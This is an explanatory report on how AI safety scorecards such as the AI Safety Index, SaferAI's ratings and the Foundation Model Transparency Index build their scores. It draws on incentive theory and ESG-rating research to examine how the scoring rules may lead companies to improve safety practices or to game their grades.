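# How scoring rules in AI safety scorecards shape what organisations do

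## What AI safety scorecards are and how their scores are built

An AI safety scorecard is a published assessment that grades AI companies against a fixed list of items, such as whether a company tests its models for help with biological weapons or protects employees who report dangers. Non-profit organisations and university groups produce most of these scorecards, largely from public documents. Companies don't need a passing grade to release a model. A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition covers nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

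The scoring rule is the full procedure that turns evidence on the items into a grade. It determines how much a company's grade improves when it publishes a document, hires an outside tester or makes a vague promise more specific. Current rules differ enough to reverse the ranking of two large companies.

### Safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

Safety frameworks make up much of what the assessors read. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes these policies as processes that define when a system has reached a high-risk level of capability and that trigger risk assessments and safeguards at that point. For instance, if a model could substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company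 must have certain protections against theft and misuse in place before release.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, defined capability levels and matched them with required safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It has since revised the policy several times, most substantially in February 2026.

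Companies began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

Frameworks started as voluntary documents, but two sets of rules now give them legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they use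 outside assessors and how they secure their models against theft. This duty also covers models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how outsiders were involved. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what counts as a "violation".

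SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

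Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by voluntarily signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the handful of companies whose models cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. It requires them to write a framework for identifying and reducing risks throughout a model's life, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* lists the risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation".

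The Code is detailed about procedure. Signatories follow a structured process to compile their list of risks, according to the extracts in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The institute's companion sheet, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), shows that they must also base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. METR (2025) has turned the chapter into a sample framework, with example language and blank sections for a developer to fill in.

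California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas signatories of the Code submit theirs to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 therefore helps assessors who work from public documents more directly. Neither regime assigns grades, and the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the relevant legal provisions as background, with a warning that they are not a marking scheme.

### From evidence to a grade

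The sections that follow mainly discuss three scorecards. The AI Safety Index is the broadest. The second, by SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only safety frameworks; Stelling and Murray's study describes the method. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which began at Stanford, grades disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers what companies reveal about how they build, test and distribute their main models, so safety is only part of its subject.

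| | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI ratings | FMTI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Items | 37, in six domains | 65, in four dimensions | 100, in three domains |
| Evidence | Public documents, press reports, test results, company survey | Safety frameworks only | Company transparency reports, or public information |
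| What gets a score | Each domain, as a letter grade | Each item, at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% | Each item, yes or no |
| Weights | Domains equal; reviewers' discretion inside a domain | Set item by item; dimensions equal | One point per item |
| Result | Letter, with a score on a 4.3-point scale | Percentage | Points out of 100 |

The first step is to choose the items, which matters because a practice with no item earns nothing directly. SaferAI's list comes from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and Murray call it an aspirational benchmark and expect low scores from a young industry. The Future of Life Institute instead favours items on which public evidence can distinguish companies. It leaves out spending on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. Its list includes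 one item for answering the institute's own survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

A scorecard's results also depend on which companies it covers. Stelling and colleagues grade only those that kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework, so a company can avoid a bad score by not publishing one. Mistral made the promise but published no framework, so it has no SaferAI score, while the AI Safety Index gives it an F for safety frameworks.

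Assessors then gather the evidence. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected material up to 3 June, including technical reports, leaders' public statements, investigative journalism and results on outside safety tests. It also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five returned. It cannot verify what individual companies claim and assumes that their official reports are truthful. SaferAI once drew on all public documents but later narrowed its scope to frameworks. It reasoned that a research paper may describe a one-off experiment while a framework records a standing commitment, and that a wider scope favours large companies that publish a lot. For the FMTI, Wan and colleagues ask companies to fill in a transparency report themselves. Six of the thirteen did not, so the researchers gathered the information for those companies. AI agents helped with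 the search, and people reviewed every finding.

The three scorecards differ most clearly in how they score. SaferAI breaks each item into a checklist. One item, for example, covers whether the framework sets out the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, which could be stated as a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage or a scenario. A passing reference scores 10%, a partial treatment with sparse detail 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps 50%. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because the researchers think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a bare mention than to distinguish two middling efforts. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency across companies.

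An FMTI item is simpler. The company earns the point only if it discloses enough to satisfy the item's published notes. One item covers disclosure of the computing power used for a model's final training run, and another covers disclosure of its risk thresholds.

The AI Safety Index grades companies by domain, such as "risk assessment" or "governance and accountability", and does not score the individual items within each domain. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, read the evidence on the items and give each company a letter grade for the domain, though not every expert grades every domain. They grade against absolute standards rather than ranking companies against one another, and each expert decides how much weight to give each item. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and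 keeping grades consistent across experts and domains.

After scoring comes weighting and combining. A weight is the share of the final score that an item or domain can contribute. SaferAI's overall score is an average of averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\sum_{i} w_{di}\,s_{di}$$

Here $s_{di}$ is the score on item $i$ in dimension $d$, and the weights $w_{di}$ within a dimension add up to one. The four dimensions are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on them, for an average of 34%, the highest of the twelve. A few items depart from the formula. Where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, such as running strong evaluations itself or commissioning them from others, SaferAI counts the higher score.

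The AI Safety Index also averages twice, first across the experts who graded a domain and then across the six domains. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the result, however many items it has. The safety frameworks domain has four items and the information sharing domain has ten, so if experts treat the items within each domain equally, a safety frameworks item counts two and a half times as much as an information sharing item. The FMTI has no explicit weights, but because every item is worth one point, topics with more items count for more. Twelve items cover how companies acquire training data and five cover a model's risks, so data acquisition can change the total more than twice as much as risks can.

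Only the AI Safety Index converts its scores into letter grades. SaferAI and the FMTI publish the number and leave readers to decide what counts as a good score. The Index uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B− is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0. Its results table is consistent with a rule that a company must reach a grade's value to receive that grade. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+, although it is much closer to a B−. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the table but as a C+ in the text, and the Future of Life Institute does not explain the discrepancy.

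The last step, publication, determines what a company can learn from its grade. Stelling and colleagues print a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for all 780 combinations of company and item, so a company that wants a higher score can look up what to write. The AI Safety Index includes its evidence, selected comments and recommendations for each company, but the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. Because there are no item scores, a company can only guess how many points a given change would bring. The FMTI researchers discuss the results with companies before finalising them, and a company can gain points in the same edition by disclosing more during that exchange.

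### How far the scorecards agree

Different scoring rules can produce different rankings. SaferAI put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, and the AI Safety Index also places Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their assessment's narrower scope. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more wording that leaves decisions to the company's discretion. The other two scorecards also count work outside the framework, such as safety research, but none of the three directly measures which company is safer.

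The scorecards are also not fully independent of one another or of the companies. The Future of Life Institute takes the items and some of the evidence for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, and its own panel does only the grading. It used AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research in the same way. When two of these scorecards agree about a framework, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as the researchers disclose, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%.

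AI Lab Watch has had no update since September 2025. Another forerunner, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, never became a regular scorecard. Jide Alaga and colleagues at GovAI published it in 2024 to give governments, academics and civil society a method for judging frameworks. The rubric grades a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, which are supported by 21 indicators. The paper did not apply the rubric to any company. Stelling and Murray argue that broad criteria of this kind, such as "robustness", name a desirable property but leave open which practices would satisfy it. That objection explains much of SaferAI's preference for 65 narrow items. However, a company can satisfy a checklist of narrow items with a badly designed process. Stelling and Murray acknowledge that their method would credit a company for defining capability thresholds even if it had set them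 too high to catch a dangerous model.

A company's percentage score depends heavily on the standard used. In an early exercise, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' safety policies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave the same companies 34% and 18%. The two exercises used different documents as well as different standards, so the lower scores don't show a decline. The SaferAI scores given here are based on older documents, including the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and the Future of Life Institute lists a July 2026 update to SaferAI's ratings.

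### Who reads the grades

A grade influences a company only through the people who see it. Stelling and colleagues intend their ratings for several groups. Regulators can use them to check whether a framework meets legal requirements, and investors can use them to judge their exposure to AI risks. Businesses that build products on a company's models may inherit some of its liabilities, so they also have reason to check its rating. Campaigners can cite a low score when they call for regulation. Stelling and colleagues also point to work suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Wan and colleagues hope to reach a similar audience, as well as journalists and consumers. These are mostly intended readers, so listing them is weak evidence that a recruit has turned down a job, or a customer a contract,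 because of a grade.

Press attention is easier to observe. eWeek put the top grade in its headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The same month, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), also about a third-party review, led with the weakening of companies' commitments. Coverage can also lose detail. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described 100% on SaferAI's scale as exemplary implementation of safety measures. SaferAI describes the scale in similar words, but its assessors read only the companies' frameworks, so a perfect score would show that a company's commitments were excellent, not that it had carried them out.

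### Three older kinds of rating

Research on how organisations respond to AI scorecards is young, but ESG ratings, hospital star ratings and credit scores have been studied for longer. An ESG rating grades a company's environmental, social and governance record, and rating firms sell it mainly to investors. Some funds choose or weight their holdings by these ratings, so a change can affect demand for a company's shares. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, gives hospitals one to five stars to help patients compare them. Separate Medicare programmes raise or cut hospital payments using many of the same kinds of measure, though the stars themselves do not set payments. A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. Lenders use it to decide whether to offer a loan and at what interest rate, so it has the most immediate consequences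 of the three.

AI safety scorecards mostly affect only a company's reputation. Fines under SB 53 depend on a company's conduct and its own framework, and a company with an F can sell its models as freely as one with a C+. Where money or access depends on a score, organisations have more reason to make real improvements, but also more reason to game the score, which means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. Evidence from older fields, such as the scoring of hospitals or borrowers, can therefore show which kinds of rule lead to which response, but it is a poor guide to how strong that response would be among AI companies today. It would become a better guide if governments or large customers began to make contracts depend on the grades.

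The older fields also have better means of checking a score. A lender finds out within a few years whether a borrower repaid, and the hospital ratings draw on deaths and readmissions. AI scorecards mainly concern catastrophes that have not happened, so a company's grade cannot be checked against a comparable record. ESG ratings have a similar problem because they lack a single agreed outcome to predict. The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to measure a scoring rule's effects. Researchers can compare thousands of hospitals, or millions of borrowers, on either side of a score boundary and estimate its effect. For AI, they have only nine, twelve or thirteen companies to compare, all facing new laws and fierce competition in the same months, so one firm's change of policy can look like an effect of the scoring rule when it had another cause.

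## What one more point is worth to a company

The publisher of a scorecard decides how many points a safety step earns, but the people who read the grade determine what those points are worth. If recruits avoid companies with poor grades, or regulators look at them more closely, a company has a reason to spend effort on its score. In the simplest model, it takes a step when the value of the extra points exceeds the cost:

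$$v \times \Delta p > c$$

Here $v$ is the value the company puts on one point, $\Delta p$ is the number of points the step would add and $c$ is the cost of the step. Value and cost are both in units of effort, which can stand for staff time or money. The cost is net of any other benefit to the company, such as winning a customer who wants to see an audit. If the law already requires a step, its extra cost is close to zero, and the company will collect the points even if it cares little about its grade.

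The formula leaves out the step's effect on safety, because assessors award points only for what they can see. A step that raises the score is an improvement if it also raises what the score is meant to measure, and gaming if it doesn't. The same edit to a document can be either. For example, a company can gain points from SaferAI by making a tentative promise firm, which is an improvement if the company then acts on the promise and gaming if it carries on as before. The fines under SB 53 do, however, make empty promises more expensive.

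### An example company

A hypothetical AI company faces a scorecard with four items, each worth 10 points, and has done none of them yet. Two are documents: a published policy that protects employees who report dangers, and clearer wording in its safety framework. The third is a human uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people carry out steps towards something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon, with and without help from the company's model. The fourth is an external audit, in which outsiders check whether the company follows its framework.

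| Item | Points | Cost | Safety value | Worth doing if a point is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published whistleblowing policy | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Clearer framework wording | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Human uplift trial | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| External audit | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0.5 |

Within an item, each unit of effort earns the same number of points, so half an uplift trial takes 2 units of effort and earns 5 points. The company therefore either completes an item or never starts it.

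If a point is worth 0.3 units of effort to the company, the 10 points for each item are worth 3. That is enough to justify writing each of the two documents, but not running the trial or commissioning the audit. The company therefore collects 20 of the 40 points, with a safety value of 1.5 out of a possible 15.5. If a point is worth 0.45, the company also runs the trial, and the safety value rises to 7.5. At 0.6, it commissions the audit too, and the safety value reaches 15.5.

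When a point is worth little to the company, it therefore writes documents and does little else to improve safety. When a point is worth 0.3, the company has half the points but only about a tenth of the safety value. Making a point worth more may also have no visible effect over a wide range. If its worth tripled from 0.12 to 0.36, the company would still write the same two documents, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it didn't care about its grade.

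These results depend on the numbers, and especially on giving equal points for unequal work, as the FMTI does. A different scoring rule could change the company's choices. The documents also have some value, since a whistleblowing policy may reveal a problem that no trial was designed to find. In this example, though, each unit of effort adds 1.6 to safety when spent on the audit and 0.5 when spent on the clearer wording, while the wording earns five times as many points per unit of effort.

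### Safety work that earns no points

So far the example has assumed that the company's other safety work continues as before, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows why it may not. The paper studies an employer, or "principal", who hires an "agent" to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

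Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner without some attention to detail, and that the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task. They also assume that the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide the time as the owner asks.

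If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, the builder earns extra money for an hour spent on speed but not for an equally tiring hour spent on details. The builder then puts all the time into speed, and the job becomes worthless. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

Most tasks don't compete so completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the best reward. If the principal can measure task 1 perfectly and cannot measure task 2 at all, it simplifies to:

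$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more work on each task is worth to the principal. $C_{12}$ is how much work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly task 2 becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. The fraction $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of task 2 that the agent gives up for each extra unit of task 1. So the best reward is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the reward should be larger than $B_1$. For instance, a company that has to document its model evaluations for a scorecard may find it easier to run good ones.

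Displacement can change the conclusion about the example company. Suppose each unit of effort on scored items takes half a unit away from unscored safety research, and a unit of that research has a safety value of 2. When a point is worth 0.3, the two documents add 1.5 to safety but displace research worth 2, so the company is slightly less safe than it would be without the scorecard. When a point is worth 0.6, the company spends 11 units on the four items, which adds 15.5 to safety and displaces research worth 11, so the higher stakes are now clearly better. But if the research is worth 3 per unit, the scorecard does harm at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 alike, and it is right to offer no reward, as it was for the owner in the building example.

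It is hard to tell from outside how much scorecard work displaces other work at AI companies. A wealthy company can hire more people, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a small team may have to answer an assessor's questions itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another. An AI company could assign scorecards to its policy staff so that its researchers don't have to work on them. This would protect the research, but it would also make the company's documents more likely to differ from what the researchers do.

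### When a scoring rule can induce real work

Even when a scorecard covers a kind of work, a company may find an easier way to get the points than doing that work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when an evaluator can prevent this. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, called "features", and chooses how to turn them into a score.

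The paper's main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark and copying raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to the one mark it affects. Cheating is then the fastest way to raise the test mark and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework mark, but matching one hour of studying would take 40 minutes of each. If marks rise in a straight line with effort, studying is the best use of time whenever each mark makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade. If only the test counts, the student will cheat instead of studying.

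The teacher's options disappear if dishonesty becomes easy enough. Suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 instead of 3. The student can now match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and has 12 minutes left over to raise the marks further. No choice of weights will make studying worthwhile. In general, the teacher can induce the student to spend all their effort on studying only if

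$$\frac{s_T}{g_T} + \frac{s_H}{g_H} \geq 1$$

where $s_T$ and $s_H$ are what an hour of studying adds to the test and homework marks, $g_T$ is what an hour of cheating adds to the test mark and $g_H$ is what an hour of copying adds to the homework mark.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version of this for any number of activities and results. If people can match all the visible results of the desired work with less total effort by doing other things, no rule that rewards better results will get them to do that work. If they can't, a weighted sum of the results will, if the evaluator chooses the right weights. A weighted sum can produce any division of effort that a more complicated formula can.

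The evidence a scorecard requires is at least as important as how it calculates the score. Suppose the example company could earn the 10 points for an uplift trial by writing a paragraph about its plans for one, at a cost of 1. It would never run the trial to improve its score, however much a point was worth. The publisher could fix this by requiring evidence that only a real trial would produce. It could also include several items that a single real trial would satisfy, such as detailed methods, full results and comments from outside reviewers, so that faking all of them would cost more than running the trial.

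SaferAI's framework-only ratings are an extreme case because a company can earn every point through what it writes in its framework. However the points are weighted, the score gives the company no reason to carry out its commitments. Any pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere, such as SB 53's fines or employees who take the framework seriously.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people know the scoring rule and respond to it perfectly. AI companies often know less than that. The AI Safety Index, for example, has no item scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who don't fully understand the rule, and to people who want a good chance of passing rather than the highest possible score. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping a rule secret is a robust defence against gaming, because people can learn about the rule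 by watching the decisions it leads to, and secrecy favours insiders who already know how it works.

### Which companies respond to being rated

The value of a point on an AI safety scorecard is hard to observe, but for ESG ratings, researchers can at least see how investors respond. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) followed 3,665 listed US companies through 4,679 changes in their ratings from MSCI, a large rating firm, between 2013 and 2020. Funds with an explicit ESG objective held on average 13.1% less of a company two years after a downgrade, and 17.1% more two years after an upgrade. These funds owned only 0.03% of the average company in September 2020, so downgraded companies lost very little investment directly. The effect on share prices was more noticeable, with returns 2.37% lower than expected over the year after a downgrade.

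The companies did not change their capital spending in response, and Berg and his colleagues found no significant change in how they managed environmental or social issues. Their governance, however, improved after downgrades and tended to deteriorate after upgrades. The researchers speculate that reforming governance is cheaper and less controversial, which would make it comparable to the example company's two documents. Part of the pattern may be ordinary fluctuation, because governance counts towards the overall rating, and an unusually bad spell can cause a downgrade and then end by itself.

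Stronger evidence that ratings can change behaviour comes from KLD Research & Analytics, an early rater of companies' social and environmental records. In 2001 KLD began covering all of the roughly 1,000 largest listed US companies, and in 2003 it added about 2,000 smaller ones. It chose them by size rather than by environmental record, so researchers can compare newly rated companies with those that remained unrated without worrying that the cleanest ones had signed up.

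Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel used this expansion to study several hundred companies in *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, particularly those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. According to Sharkey and Bromley's summary in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), the main result was that newly rated companies with a poor rating tended to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies.

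Sharkey and Bromley then asked whether companies also respond when their competitors are rated. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and compared each company's emissions over time as KLD rated more of the firms selling similar products. A company's emissions were about 6.6% lower for each percentage-point increase in the share of its competitors that were rated. At that rate, a ten-point increase would cut emissions roughly in half, which is hard to believe. The researchers measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates changes at companies with emissions near zero, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

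Companies' responses also depended on their industry. Poorly rated companies cut emissions as more competitors received ratings only if they were in highly competitive or heavily regulated industries. Companies with a good, mixed or neutral rating did so in every type of industry. Unrated companies did so only in heavily regulated industries, perhaps because they expected to be rated themselves or copied their competitors. Sharkey and Bromley call these differences preliminary because companies were not randomly assigned to industries. The differences fit the model, though, because a bad rating does more harm when customers can easily switch to a competitor or a regulator is already watching.

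The emissions studies are also useful because they measure something other than the rating. Their data come from a public register to which companies must report by law, with fines for false reports, so better paperwork alone would not produce the result. Many of the available improvements were cheap. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing the solution in its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had supervisors check for leaks every four hours. Cheap steps can therefore bring real benefits, unlike in the example company, where they are the least valuable.

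A third KLD study found the opposite response to a good rating. In the early 1990s, KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. Lewis and Carlos (2022), in *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue*, compared changes in giving at companies with and without the label. The sample was 379 companies, according to their business school, BYU Marriott (2022). In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, Lewis and Carlos report that companies with the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from just above 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies below the threshold, which KLD had hoped to encourage, did not respond.

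Lewis and Carlos found that the gap between the two groups had lasted for many years before KLD introduced the label, so a return to normal after one unusually generous year is unlikely to explain the drop. They argue that the label embarrassed companies. Most investors at the time believed that a company's job was to make money for shareholders, and they took praise for generosity as a sign that managers were giving that money away. In the model's terms, a point had negative value. Lewis and Carlos expect the same drop today on issues that remain contested, but not on corporate giving, since attitudes to it have changed. The AI Safety Index's item on the superintelligence statement may be an example, since a company whose investors hope it will build superintelligence could lose more from endorsing the statement than it gains from the grade.

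Lewis had earlier offered a simpler explanation, described in BYU Marriott's *Professor Receives William H. Newman Award* (2017). A company giving 2% could cut back to 1.5% and keep the same reputation at a "lower cost". Giving more than 1.5% earned no further credit, so $\Delta p$ was zero. If the label embarrassed individual companies, they should have dropped below 1.5% to lose it, whereas companies saving money should have stopped at or just above 1.5%. An average of about 1.5% is compatible with either explanation or a mixture of both.

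The KLD findings conflict less than they seem to. Cutting emissions can save materials and reduce the risk of lawsuits, while every extra dollar of charity is a cost, so poorly rated companies had more reason to improve on emissions than on charity. Also, most of the better-rated companies in Sharkey and Bromley's study had neutral ratings, with neither strengths nor concerns. Good ratings made up only 11.5% of all ratings in their sample in 2001 and 4.7% in 2004. Their results therefore can't rule out that companies relax after a good rating, as Lewis and Carlos found for charity and Berg and his colleagues found for governance.

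The disagreement over environmental performance is harder to explain. Chatterji and Toffel found that poor ratings led to lower emissions, while Berg and his colleagues found no environmental response to downgrades. One possible reason is that the KLD study covered companies receiving their first rating, whereas the MSCI study covered changes to existing ratings. A first bad rating may shock managers and investors more than a later downgrade, which may add little to what they already know. The studies also used different measures. The KLD study used pounds of toxic chemicals, and the MSCI study used MSCI's assessment of environmental management, so a company that fixed its leaks without changing its formal policies could count as improved in the first and unchanged in the second.

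## Credit in proportion to performance

Under proportional credit, points rise steadily with performance, so a company gains from every improvement and loses from every decline, wherever it starts. If companies with KLD's charity label cut their giving because larger donations earned no further credit, proportional credit would have given them a reason not to. Each point is also worth about the same, so no company has an unusually strong reason to fake one. These advantages make proportional credit the usual default.

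### The case for a straight line

The formal argument comes from *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987), which is about an agent who works over a long period and can adjust their effort along the way. Suppose a salesperson earns a bonus for making 100 sales in a year. Someone who reaches 100 in October has no reason to make another sale, and someone who has made only 40 by then has no reason to try. A fixed commission on each sale gives both of them the same reason to make the next one.

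In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best rule counts how often each kind of observable event occurs and pays a fixed amount for each:

$$\text{reward} = a + b_1 n_1 + b_2 n_2 + \dots + b_N n_N$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of events of the first kind, $b_1$ is the payment for each and $a$ is a fixed sum. A scorecard that adds up weighted items has the same form. Holmstrom and Milgrom trace the result partly to the agent's many options, which let it "undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear functions" of the results.

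The proof requires the agent's dislike of risk to stay the same however much they have already earned. In one version, it also requires results to fluctuate randomly, often and by small amounts. *Incentives between firms and within*, a survey of this research, explains that in the older one-period model a linear contract is best only under very special assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix later derived contracts like Holmstrom and Milgrom's under less restrictive conditions, so the result holds more widely than it first appeared.

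AI safety scorecards fit the model loosely, because it describes a steady stream of small events and a company revises its safety framework only once or twice a year. Even if points rise linearly with performance, the benefit to the company may not. If the press reports only who came first, a company can gain ten points and receive nothing for them.

Jensen's *Paying People to Lie* (2003) makes a more practical case, using managers' bonuses. A typical bonus starts when a manager reaches 80% of a target and stops growing at 120%. Managers close to either limit can gain by moving sales or expenses from one year to another. Managers at one heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales early, then paid to finish assembling them there. They earned their bonuses, but the company lost money. Jensen proposes that bonuses rise in a straight line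 with performance, with no lower or upper limit.

Even a smooth pay curve can reward uneven performance. In another of Jensen's examples, a manager earns $10,000 for reaching 80% of the target, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. A manager who hits the target every year earns $12,000 a year, but one who alternates between 80% and 120% averages $15,000 for the same total output. If pay rose in a straight line, the manager would gain nothing by alternating.

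A company can still gain by lying when credit rises in a straight line with performance. If a point is worth $v$ and the expected penalty for faking it is $k$, a company that cares only about its score will fake the point whenever $v > k$. A grade boundary increases the temptation to fake the point that crosses it, because that point also earns a higher grade. Removing the boundary removes this extra temptation, but the company will fake ordinary points if they are easy to fake. Jensen accepts that dishonest managers would still exaggerate their results, and relies on good controls and heavy penalties to stop them.

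Jensen adds that the line must be steep enough to justify extra effort. He also warns against measuring performance with a ratio, because people can raise a ratio by shrinking its denominator. A manager whose bonus depends on the percentage return on assets, for instance, may keep a small investment that returns 40% rather than take a large one that returns 20%, even though the large one would earn more money.

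The main argument against Jensen is that targets motivate people. He cites a review of more than 500 studies of goal setting, about 90% of which found positive results. Jensen replies that such studies rarely measure the harm from gaming, but he concedes that there is not yet good evidence on whether targets do more good than harm. He also describes a laboratory experiment in which people who had narrowly missed a goal lied about their results 34.8% of the time, even with no money at stake, compared with 14.8% for people told only to do their best. A publisher who removes targets from the scoring rule may therefore still see some gaming if companies set their own targets, such as beating a rival.

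### When partial credit pays for the easy part

Partial credit lets a scorecard reward progress within an item, but the early steps may take far less work than the later ones. SaferAI's scale has this problem. The table paraphrases Stelling and colleagues' definition of each level and shows how much credit a company gains by reaching it from the level below.

| Score on the item | What the framework shows | Extra credit |
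|---|---|---|
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail | 10 |
| 25% | Some sign that the company has started thinking about implementation | 15 |
| 50% | A structured approach, partly in place, with important gaps | 25 |
| 75% | A thorough approach with minor gaps | 25 |
| 90% | A complete and mature approach | 15 |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment of every aspect | 10 |

A company earns as much credit for mentioning a subject, which may take only a sentence, as for improving from excellent to exemplary. These small amounts add up across 65 items. A company that scored 25% on every item would have come third of the twelve, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. One that scored 50% on every item would have come first by 16 percentage points, despite having important gaps in all of them.

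Companies have not earned much of the credit available for written commitments. The median score was 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. Perhaps the gain was too small to matter to them. An item of average weight is worth about 1.5 percentage points of the total, so raising its score from 25% to 50% adds only about 0.4 points, which few readers would notice. Detailed promises may also expose a company to legal liability, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

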